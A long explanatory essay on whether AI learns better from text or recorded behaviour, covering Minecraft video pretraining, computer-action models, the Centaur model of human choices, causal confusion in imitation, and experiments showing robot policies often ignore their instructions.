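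In a November 2025 essay, Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and a founder of the company World Labs, called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argued that seeing and acting shaped intelligence long before language did. She wrote that AI needs world models that keep a scene consistent in three dimensions, accept images and actions as well as words, and predict what an action will do. She pointed out that leading models at the time were barely better than chance at estimating distances or working out how an object would look when rotated. In the July trials, a cursor that reported distances greatly helped a language model with the robot arm, which fits her criticism.

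The usual reply is that most robot models of this kind still start from models trained on text. RT-2 and π0 build on vision-language models, and Gemini Robotics builds on Gemini. Even *Open-HumanWAM* starts from a text-to-video generator, and a language model wrote the captions for most of its human footage. If text were unnecessary, more of the leading systems would probably do without it.

The reply shows that text is useful. LeCun and Li can accept this, since they claim that text isn't enough, and the evidence on movement largely supports them. RT-2 gained no new motions from the web, and policies trained on movement still beat Astra at pouring and stacking. Engineers also have a practical reason to start from pretrained models, which are already available and would be expensive to train from scratch.

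People also use language to tell these robots what they want, which has little to do with physics. V-JEPA 2 can work towards a goal shown in a photograph, such as an open drawer, but it is much harder to show in a photograph that the drawer should stay shut until the child has gone to bed.

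## Models trained on records of what people do

Videos of people in kitchens are hard for a robot to learn from because they don't include commands and because a robot's gripper differs from a human hand. Recordings of people using computers also lack commands, but a model can use the same keyboard and mouse inputs as a person.

### Working out which keys a player pressed

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found a way to add the missing commands to videos of Minecraft, a game of mining and building. The method of Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, has three steps:

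1. Paid players play the game while a computer records the screen, the keys and the mouse. The largest set of these recordings lasted 1,962 hours.
2. An inverse dynamics model learns from the recordings to identify the action at each moment. It then labels about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet.
3. A policy learns from the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

The inverse model and the policy both predict the action aₜ, but from different evidence. For a video with T frames, they estimate

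inverse model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)
policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The inverse model is given the whole clip, including the frames after each action. If a door is shut in one frame and open in the next, the player almost certainly clicked on it. The policy has to predict the click while the door is still shut, and whether the player clicks depends on what they want. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth of the data that a cloned policy did. The inverse model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it.

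The cloned policy learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make simple objects, though much less reliably than people. A crafting table takes a proficient player about 970 actions. The paid players made an average of 5.44 an hour, and the policy made 0.19. After further training on recordings of players building a basic house, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and began making wooden and stone tools.

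Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than twenty minutes. A network that started from scratch earned almost no reward. Collecting one log takes sixty attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. The agent that started from the cloned policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games and an iron pickaxe in over 80%, compared with 12% and 57% for people. The researchers had to penalise it for moving too far from the cloned policy, because otherwise it forgot skills before they became useful. Sutton is right that imitation alone doesn't aim at an outcome, but in this case reinforcement learning made very little progress without it.

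### From one game to the whole screen

Labelling actions from video is harder in some games than in others. When a car is pressed against a wall, for example, turning the wheel hardly changes the image (*Pixels to Keys*, 2026). A camera may also keep moving after the player has let go of the controls. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, avoided much of this guesswork by using videos with an on-screen picture of the player's controller that shows which buttons are being pressed. A separate network finds this picture and reads the buttons from it (*Cortex*, 2026). This gave the researchers 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games.

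*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, who recorded their key presses directly. The largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, outputs actions at least twenty times a second on a single graphics card and can play parts of 3D games such as Doom and Quake.

In February 2026, the company Standard Intelligence extended OpenAI's method from one game to computer use in general. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the company's model, FDM-1, which predicts the next key press or mouse movement from a video of the screen. Contractors recorded 40,000 hours of labelled computer use to train an inverse model, which then labelled the company's 11 million hours of screen recordings. FDM-1 learned from some of those recordings.

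Some computer actions, such as copying a sentence, don't immediately change the screen, so the inverse model can't identify the copy command until the sentence appears somewhere else. It first labels the actions it can predict with the most confidence, then uses those labels to infer the rest. In the company's tests, policies trained on these labels became better at mouse tasks than policies trained on the contractors' recordings, but they learned to type more slowly, probably because of errors in the labels.

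FDM-1 can shape a gear in a 3D design program and find a fault in a mock banking app by trying many different screens. After training on less than an hour of driving recordings, it used the arrow keys to steer a real car through turns around a block in San Francisco. A version that hadn't been trained on screen recordings predicted the driver's key presses less accurately, so some of what FDM-1 had learned from those recordings evidently carried over to driving.

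Standard Intelligence didn't start from a pretrained language model when it built FDM-1, so the model is unusually informative about what recorded behaviour can teach. FDM-1 still had text to learn from, because its training data includes about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts and the recordings show menus, documents and code.

The company also claimed that agents built on vision-language models can't do long tasks. Later models have disproved this. Claude Fable 5.2 worked for about five hours on each job in Robots' Last Exam. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought GPT-6 Astra's computer use might be the start of the era of artificial general intelligence.

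Screen recordings can also improve models already trained on large amounts of text and pictures. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used an inverse model to turn 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million labelled steps. Further training on these steps raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. *Watch and Learn* (2025) labels tutorials in a similar way and can also look up a relevant tutorial when the agent receives a task.

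*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) adds the effects of actions to the training. The model learns to identify the click that led from one screenshot to the next, and to predict the next screenshot from a click, such as one that opens a drop-down list. Ma and colleagues combined the same two tasks in their experiments on learning verbs, using phrases instead of clicks.

The players who worked with Yue and colleagues made their recordings to train a model. Standard Intelligence doesn't say whether the people whose screens appear in its 11 million hours of video agreed to this use.

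### Choices written out as sentences

Psychologists have long recorded a simpler kind of behaviour, in which people in experiments choose repeatedly between a few options. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psych-101, a dataset of 160 of these experiments containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

Binz and colleagues wrote every experiment out in English. In one example, the text begins with instructions to choose between two slot machines, labelled B and C, and try to win points. Each following sentence records which key the participant pressed and how many points they won or lost. Special marks enclose the key's name, so the model can learn to predict what comes after the opening mark.

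Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on this data and called the result Centaur. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The loss counted only the tokens that stood for people's choices, so training did not reward predicting the instructions. This is behavioural cloning in text, with a person's key press as the action and the written record as the observation.

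The researchers tested Centaur by measuring the average surprisal it assigned to people's choices, where a lower value means better prediction. The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
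| New story, familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A surprisal of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the training data. The third added an option to a task that Centaur had seen with two. (Its training data did include tasks with more than three.)

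The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which offers five answers to each question. If the experiment also offered five, giving each answer equal probability would have scored ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The extra training clearly helped even on these questions, but the result would then be weak evidence that Centaur can predict people's choices in an entirely new area.

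Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

In *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on descriptions of YouTube videos together with their views, likes and replays. The text gives each scene a score from 0 to 100 for how often viewers replayed it. In one test, the researchers hid some of these scores and counted the model's prediction as correct if it was within five points.

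| Hidden numbers | Trained model (%) | Best GPT-4 result (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few scenes at random | 64.8 | 38.1 | 10.0 |
| Every scene | 17.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 |

When the model was given the replay numbers for the other scenes, it did far better than GPT-4, which had received only a few examples. Without those numbers, its lead almost disappeared. Most of its accuracy probably came from the similarity between neighbouring scenes' numbers, and much less from having learned what makes people rewatch a scene.

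*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes several models trained on other sources. Be.FM learned from the research literature on behaviour, Socrates from large social surveys and HumanLLM from social media. All these models receive behaviour as text, so they don't allow a clean comparison between learning from words and learning from actions. Such a model can learn about a person's hesitation, posture or tone of voice only if someone has written it down.

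### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Centaur could also score well while ignoring the task, because people often repeat themselves and a model might predict the next key press from the earlier ones. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by changing the text of four experiments. Removing the instructions reduced Centaur's accuracy only slightly. In another version, Live Science reports, they replaced the task with the instruction "Please choose option A". People would then choose A, but Centaur didn't adjust its predictions to match. Ding compares it to a student who has learned to guess the right answers without understanding the subject. Xie and Zhu also found that, on two tasks, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when it saw only a person's past choices.

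Binz and colleagues' main evidence against memorisation is that Centaur still predicts people's choices well when the story is new or the task is altered. But a shortcut learned in training can also work after such changes. For example, a model could predict that people will repeat choices that earned them points, which they probably do whether the story is about spaceships or magic carpets.

Oh and Gobet looked for the shortcut in more experiments. They trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed parts of the text. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

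R = (ln k − L_changed) / (ln k − L_original)

L is the average surprisal at people's choices, and k is the number of options, so ln k is the value of L for guessing evenly. R is 1 if the change does not worsen the model's predictions and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. The table gives the averages for eight models and 27 experiments.

| What the text still contains | R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
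| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with placeholders for what people saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices alone | −0.26 |

The models therefore depended heavily on what people saw and what happened after each choice. The instructions mattered much less, which agrees with Liu and Ding. The models may still have understood the task, because a record of someone pressing keys and winning points already shows fairly well what the task is. A human reader could often work it out without the instructions too.

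Scores below zero mean that the models made confident mistakes, since a model with well-calibrated confidence should do about as well as guessing even when it lacks information. This is probably because the models had never seen text with placeholders in it, in which case some of the measured loss comes from the strange format. The results are still evidence against the claim that past choices are generally enough, at least for these smaller models.

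According to Science (2025), other critics object that Centaur remembers too many digits and reacts too fast to be a model of the human mind. Oh and Gobet accept that such models don't explain how people think, but recommend using them to estimate how predictable behaviour is in an experiment. Psychologists can then see how much their own theories leave unexplained.

A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did. Across Oh and Gobet's models, training on human choices improved these predictions about ten times as much as a large increase in size did. But size mattered a great deal on eighteen new experiments. Only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices did better there than the best language model in the study without that training. Training on the records helped a lot with the experiments they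 covered, but predictions about unfamiliar experiments depended much more on what the original language model had learned.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A model that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones can work well while the person is in control. When the model takes control, it relies on its own earlier choices instead, which can make it useless.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that learns from pictures of the road and the dashboard may conclude that the light is the reason for braking.

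Training may not expose the mistake, because a policy that makes it can still match the driver in almost every frame. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten obstacles, each visible for ten frames. The driver brakes in every frame with an obstacle, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brake. A policy that ignores the road and brakes whenever the light is on will start and stop braking one frame late for each obstacle. It makes 20 errors, so it agrees with the driver in 98% of frames. But if the policy controls the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

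Recording twice as many frames a second makes the faulty rule look even better, because the rule still makes 20 errors but now in 2,000 frames. If the light came on in the same frame as the brake, the rule would match the recording perfectly, however long the recording was. This failure doesn't need a small initial error, unlike the gradual drift of a copied movement.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game where this seems to have happened. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than policies that didn't. But when driving, they covered little more than half the distance the others did and had almost twice as many collisions.

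Yue and colleagues found that larger models and more data can reduce the problem. They first trained small networks on a version of the braking example, and networks with more layers learned faster to respond to the obstacle instead of the light. They then tested their game-playing models by replacing some frames with others from the same game, while leaving the record of past key presses unchanged. Larger models and those trained on more data generally changed their predictions more, so they relied more on what was on the screen. A policy also needs to rely on the right part of the screen, which this test doesn't measure. A model that responded to the dashboard light, for example, could still pass.

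*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives a less optimistic view of scale. It counts several known failures as cases of causal confusion, such as a driving policy learning that a stopped car stays stopped. Each failure has needed its own remedy, and no remedy has been shown to work for another failure. The paper also describes a case where copying an input was the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data could not help.

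The direct remedy is to intervene, for example by switching the light on while the road is clear and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues' method does something similar by asking an expert what to do in selected situations, or by running policies that rely on different parts of the input and comparing their rewards. Either way, the learner gets information that the original recording didn't contain.

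### One action, many possible goals

Even a perfect record of what people do and what prompts them to do it leaves out what they want. If someone opens a drawer every evening, an observer could explain this in at least three ways.

| Value of opening the drawer | Value of leaving it shut | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
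| 0 | 0 | Opens the drawer whatever the values are |

All three explanations predict that the person will open the drawer, but how a robot should help depends on which one is right. If the first is right, a helpful robot would open the drawer for them. If the second is right, it would keep the drawer shut, and if the third is right, it wouldn't need to do anything.

The second explanation sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't rule it out. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. An explanation fits if

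p(R) = π

where π is everything the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce π whatever the rewards are, as in the third row of the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The second row takes hardly more words to describe than the first, since it only reverses the values and the way of choosing. The third row needs no account of the person's goals, so it may be simpler than the truth. An accurate description of a real person's goals and biases is long because both are complicated.

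Ordinary uncertainty about what a person believes is easier to resolve. Someone who opens the drawer may want the medicine inside, or may want scissors and wrongly believe they are there. Leaving the scissors in plain sight would help the observer tell these cases apart, provided the observer assumes that people usually take what they want when they can see it. The theorem concerns assumptions like this one. Asking the person also helps, but the answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume it is honest.

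A policy that only copies a person's actions doesn't need to represent their goal. Opening the drawer in the evening is correct under all three explanations of why the person does it. The goal matters when the recordings don't cover the situation. If the drawer jams, someone who needs medicine may want the robot to force it open, while someone who opens it out of habit would rather not have it broken.

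Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals, so they must share the assumptions that make this possible. Many of those assumptions probably appear in writing, since writers of novels, letters and complaints constantly explain why people did things. Text may therefore contain assumptions that recordings of behaviour lack.

Yue and colleagues relied on this when they added instructions to their game recordings. They used a commercial vision-language model to generate, from the recorded play, instructions the player might have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". The players had never received these instructions, which were guesses about their goals.

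They were still good enough to make the policy easier to direct. OpenAI's Minecraft policy couldn't be asked to do particular tasks, though it responded weakly to captions in an early experiment, and *NitroGen* doesn't use language. Yue and colleagues tested their policies in a Quake maze where the player must press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without an instruction, the policies consistently failed to press all three, because missing a button makes little difference to how closely a policy matches the recorded play. With the instruction "press the red button", they got through the maze much more often, although each policy made only five attempts with the instruction and five without.

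## Whether behaviour-trained robots follow instructions

Yue and colleagues' game-playing policies needed an instruction to get through the Quake maze reliably. Robot demonstrations nearly always come with instructions, so a robot that opens a drawer when told to can seem to understand the request even if it opened the drawer only because one was in front of it.

### When the picture gives away the instruction

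People who collect robot data tend to set up a scene and perform the same task in it many times. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open cabinets on sight. *LangForce* expresses the problem as an inequality:

I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side is mutual information, like the measure of how much a robot's movements reveal about a verb. It measures how much the instruction helps someone who has already seen the image predict the demonstrator's action, which equals how much they would learn about the instruction from the action. The right side is their total uncertainty about the instruction, which limits how much they can learn about it, so the left side can't be larger.

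In a scene with one task, the uncertainty is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the image alone is enough to identify the task. With two equally likely tasks, it is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The table adds two more cases and shows how often a policy would succeed if it ignored the instruction, always attempted the most common task (or any one of several equally common ones) and completed every task it attempted.

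| Tasks in the scene | Uncertainty (bits) | Success without using words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 100 |
| Two, in a ratio of 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 90 |
| Two, equally common | 1 | 50 |
| Ten, equally common | 3.32 | 10 |

*LangForce* tested this by training the same kind of policy with and without instructions. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the policy with instructions. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, each scene has one task, and the policy without instructions scored 86.0% to 99.6%. The fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks in one kitchen. There the policy without instructions scored 9.8%, almost exactly the 10% in the table, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4%.

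These results show which benchmarks a policy can pass without instructions, but they don't show that ordinary policies ignore instructions. The 97.4% figure suggests that policies learn to use instructions when the training data requires it, at least well enough to tell ten familiar sentences apart.

The remedy in *LangForce* is to reward actions that fit the instruction better than they fit the image alone. The reward is

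log π(action | image, instruction) − log p(action | image)

By Bayes' rule, this reward equals the amount by which seeing the action makes the instruction easier to predict. SALT's language term similarly favoured action codes that made the instruction easier to predict. With the reward and some changes to the network, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. A real robot arm put a block of an unfamiliar colour into a box in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2 of 30.

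The inequality limits this remedy too, because the mutual information on its left side is the average reward over the demonstrations. That average can't rise above zero in a scene with only one possible task. The gains must come from scenes where more than one task is possible, or from side effects of the training. One such side effect is that the policy trained this way kept its ability to answer questions in words, which the ordinary policy lost while learning to control a robot.

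### Asking for a different object

A more direct test keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not in Control* with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models. Each scene in their simulated test, LIBERO-Object, has six objects within reach, but only one was the target when the policies trained in that scene. The researchers asked for one of the other five, all of which had appeared in the training data. They also ran the test on real robots in six scenes.

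| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object (%) | Went for the usual object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulated | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulated | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | Simulated | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulated | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The robots mostly carried out the wrong task competently. In simulation, GR00T completed the task from the original instruction in 90.9% of attempts, even though it was no longer being told to do that task. The two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were no better at following instructions, so learning to predict how a scene will change evidently doesn't make a policy use its instructions.

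The words did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated sentence, its success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. When they kept the original instruction but replaced its nouns with random ones, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. It seems to have needed something that resembled its usual instruction, whatever object it named.

Linear probes could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's representation of the instruction. This is not very surprising, because the network had just received the object's name as input. The result shows that the network retains the name, but not that it has connected the name to an object in the picture. In one example, when the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the network's attention stayed on the tomato sauce.

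Training on the benchmark may have contributed to the problem. Before this training, π0.5's representations of instructions were grouped by the requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers were grouped mainly by the scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the failure.

On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, an unrelated sentence reduced π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten tasks. The policy therefore depended on the instruction in the kitchen where it had learned several tasks, and mostly ignored it in scenes where it had learned only one.

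### Changing the instruction midway

An instruction can also become redundant during a task. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0 and π0.5 in a simulated scene with two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The researchers told the robot to fetch one bowl, then changed the instruction to ask for the other.

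When the instruction changed at the start, the robot fetched the newly requested bowl in 80 of 80 attempts. It did so in 75 of 80 when the change came after five steps, 29 after ten, and 2 after fifteen. The gripper typically closed on a bowl only after 37 to 51 steps, so the robot stopped responding to the new instruction before it had picked anything up. In most of the later cases, it either finished the old task or stalled. The researchers call this failure to respond the "instruction black hole".

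The inequality explains why the change is so abrupt. At the first step, the scene looks the same for both tasks, so the instruction carries one bit of information that the image lacks. Ten steps later, the arm is moving toward one of the bowls, and a probe given only image features could identify the task with at least 96% accuracy. In the demonstrations, whenever the arm heads for the stove, the instruction is to fetch the bowl from the stove, so the instruction adds almost no information beyond what the image shows.

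Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't detect the problem:

1. Take any policy, and consider the moments in the demonstrations when the robot's situation already reveals the task.
2. Make a second policy that ignores the instruction at those moments and behaves as the first would if the instruction matched the situation.
3. In the demonstrations, the instruction always does match the situation, so both policies output the same actions and have the same loss.

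More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two policies either, because nobody changes their mind in them. The proof doesn't show that training will produce the second policy, which is why the experiments are needed.

A further experiment on LIBERO-Goal supports the explanation. When the instruction was changed after twenty steps to name a different object, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 changes. But when only the destination changed, it followed all 48 changes made within the first forty steps. An arm's movement towards a bowl shows which object it will pick up but not where it will put that object, so the instruction still matters for the destination.

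The network also kept attending to the instruction about as much as at the beginning. To measure its effect on movement, the researchers compared the change of course that the new task required, d, with the change the policy made, Δ:

ρ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖²

If the new task requires a move 10 centimetres to the right and the policy shifts its course by 1 centimetre in that direction, ρ is 0.1. For π0.5, ρ fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 after twenty steps. Increasing the network's attention to the new instruction therefore helped very little.

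Li and colleagues tried several remedies on changes made after about ten steps but before the grasp. The table shows the results for π0.5.

| Remedy | Completed the new task (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Strengthening the effect of the new instruction (best version) | 11.2 |
| Returning the arm to its starting position | 90.0 |
| Moving the arm to a position from a successful run of the new task | 93.1 |
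| Behavioural cloning on examples with a change of instruction | 85.2–88.8 |
| The same examples, with the instruction passing through a single token | 89.4–92.1 |

Returning the arm to the start works because the scene is ambiguous again, so the policy has to use the instruction. Moving the arm towards the new bowl also works, but there the arm's position suggests the new task, so the policy can complete it without using the instruction.

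Only the last two methods change the policy itself. Both use training examples from about 600 simulated runs in which a script moved the arm towards the new bowl and π0.5 finished the task. This seems to be the most direct remedy, since the runs supply the situations that ordinary demonstrations lack. Both methods worked less well on π0, which completed 62.5% of the new tasks after cloning and 46.2% to 55.9% with the single-token design.

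All of these tests took place in simulation, with two closely related policies, and most used the same two bowls. Moving the arm forward also requires stored examples of the new task in the same workspace. When the task changed to a different object after twenty steps on LIBERO-Goal, moving the arm forward succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 97.9% for returning it to the start.

### How much depends on the training scenes

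If one-task scenes teach policies to ignore words, scenes with many tasks should teach them to listen. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark to test this. It has 75 training tasks in six kinds of starting scene, four of which support sixteen tasks each. The average uncertainty about the task, given the scene, is

H = Σₛ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. This comes to 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO.

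The researchers trained nine policies on these scenes and measured how well each one chose the right object, place or action, even if it then carried out the task badly. On this measure, π0.5 averaged 55.7% across all the tests with its instructions and 12.3% when they were blank, so its choices clearly depended on the instructions.

To show what π0.5 had learned, the table gives its scores for instructions about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", and about properties such as colour and size.

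| Test | Spatial relations (%) | Object properties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Same instruction, objects swapped | 45.5 | 77.5 |
| Same layout, new combination of familiar terms | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Both changed | 44.9 | 34.2 |

π0's score on spatial relations fell from 98.2% to zero when the objects swapped places. These policies seem to use an instruction partly as a label for a familiar movement. For example, a policy might learn to reach for a certain spot on the table when given a certain sentence. It would then need the sentence to choose the movement, but wouldn't have to link the words to what they refer to.

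Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on sixteen of the tasks, all about object properties. For one, they built a policy on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the scenes. That policy scored 67.9% on familiar layouts but only 6.3% when the objects swapped places. The vision-language model inside π0.5 answered just 3 of the 20 questions correctly, yet π0.5 scored 75.7% on the same test. The two policies differ in other ways, but evidently a model can describe a scene well and still be a poor basis for a policy that has to follow instructions.

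The method from *LangForce* didn't help either, scoring 18.6% on new combinations of terms compared with 31.1% for the Qwen3-VL policy. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between a policy's predictions with and without an instruction. Even a mild version lowered π0.5's score on familiar layouts from 93.6% to 55.9%. Guo and colleagues suggest that with so many possible tasks, the prediction without an instruction is little more than a guess, so exaggerating the difference mostly adds noise.

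In *RoboFollow*, training on questions about images brought no consistent improvement, although it clearly helped the policies in the Toyota Research Institute's study of added data. This part of *RoboFollow* used only 800 episodes, far less data than the Toyota policies learned from.

The researchers also checked whether their training choices explained the failures. Doubling the demonstrations to fifty per task raised π0.5's score on new combinations only from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one left that score almost unchanged but raised the score on tests with both changes from 41.5% to 53.0%.

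Guo and colleagues didn't test training with more varied layouts, which is probably the most important gap. If an object is nearly always in the same place during training, a policy can learn the place instead of the object. *RoboFollow* stops policies from learning the scene instead of the instruction, but it may not prevent this other shortcut. Guo and colleagues also note that π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data.

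The failures in these experiments are therefore better evidence about policies whose final training was on a small set of similar scenes than about policies trained on many tasks in many homes and workplaces. But the problem also occurs outside simulation. In a small trial with a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and 6 of 40 attempts at new instructions about the same objects. The new tasks weren't matched for difficulty, so language may not explain all of the difference.

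### Instructions about how to move

An instruction can also specify how to do a task, as in "grasp the carrot by its green end". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies can use such advice. They collected failed attempts at simulated tasks and had a vision-language model write a correction for each one. They then repeated each attempt from the same starting position with the correction, with its advice reversed, or with no correction.

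| Second attempt | Three general policies (%) | Two policies designed to follow instructions better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.2 | 11.2 |
| Correction | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Reversed correction | 11.8 | 3.4 |

The corrections appear to do harm, but the comparison with uncorrected attempts isn't quite fair. These policies use random numbers to produce their movements, and the attempts with a correction reused the numbers from the failed attempt, while those without one used new numbers. The comparison between good and reversed advice doesn't have this problem, and good advice wasn't reliably better for any of the five policies.

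Park and colleagues suspected the training data was responsible. A robot recording usually has one instruction for the whole task, although the robot may move left, go down, close its gripper and lift. The policy therefore has little chance to learn how a phrase like "move left" should change the robot's movements. To test this, the researchers used existing annotations to generate 272,662 short instructions for 43,771 recordings, about six per recording. They trained the same five types of policy with these instructions added.

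The robot's movements became much more responsive to corrections. The researchers compared its path after a correction with its path after the reversed version. The path after the correction went further in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for policies trained on the original instructions and 50% by chance. But the overall success rate rose only from 50.9% to 52.8%, and good advice still didn't reliably produce more successes than bad advice.

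Many of these tasks don't depend on the details of the movement, so a policy can follow advice without becoming more successful. Park and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which the robot needs information given only in the instruction. In one, it must grasp a particular end of a carrot, and in another, it must put a spoon on either the nearer or farther half of a towel, as instructed. Among their successful attempts, the newly trained policies chose the correct end 35% of the time and the correct half 44% of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would average 50% on both. In the third task, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot, and every successful attempt passed over the barrier despite the instruction to approach from the other side.

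The added instructions mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned parts of objects. The policies seem to have learned to follow the kinds of advice in those instructions, but not advice in general. The evidence comes from short tasks with one type of simulated arm, and the researchers trained only a small set of additional parameters, so fuller training might do better.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, also paired short instructions with short movements, but they removed the images. They first showed how strongly an image can override an instruction, using a policy that had learned simple movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. The policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the matching image, 63% without an image, and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, which is worse than chance.

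They then cut recordings from DROID into 33,116 short movements and trained a policy to predict each movement from the instruction and the robot's position. Because this training included no images, the policy couldn't learn to use them as a shortcut. They later trained it on ordinary demonstrations with images, because a robot has to see where things are.

Lin and colleagues tested the result on a real robot arm. The three tasks were to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, and put a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene was the same for every target within a task, so the robot could identify the right target only from the instruction.

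| Training before the ordinary demonstrations | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3 |
| Short movements with images | 48.3 |
| Short movements without images | 81.7 |
| Both kinds mixed | 83.3 |

The second and third rows use the same movements and instructions, so the large difference between them comes from removing the images. The last two rows differ by only one success in 60 attempts. This is the most promising result for a remedy on a real robot, though each policy attempted each task only 20 times.

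It is less clear whether the training fixed the problem the researchers had diagnosed. In a later test of direction, the new policy followed the instruction in 99% of cases, but it again received no image. When Lin and colleagues gave it a misleading robot position, it still followed the instruction in 95% of cases. They didn't repeat the test with a misleading image, so we don't know whether the policy would now follow an instruction that conflicts with the image.

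### Why prompts steer text more readily than actions

Language models respond to prompts even before anyone trains them to follow instructions. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT-2*, attribute this to the structure of writing. A title indicates an article's topic, and a question limits the possible answers. A model that predicts the next token therefore learns to use earlier text as a guide to later text, so a user can steer it by supplying a suitable beginning.

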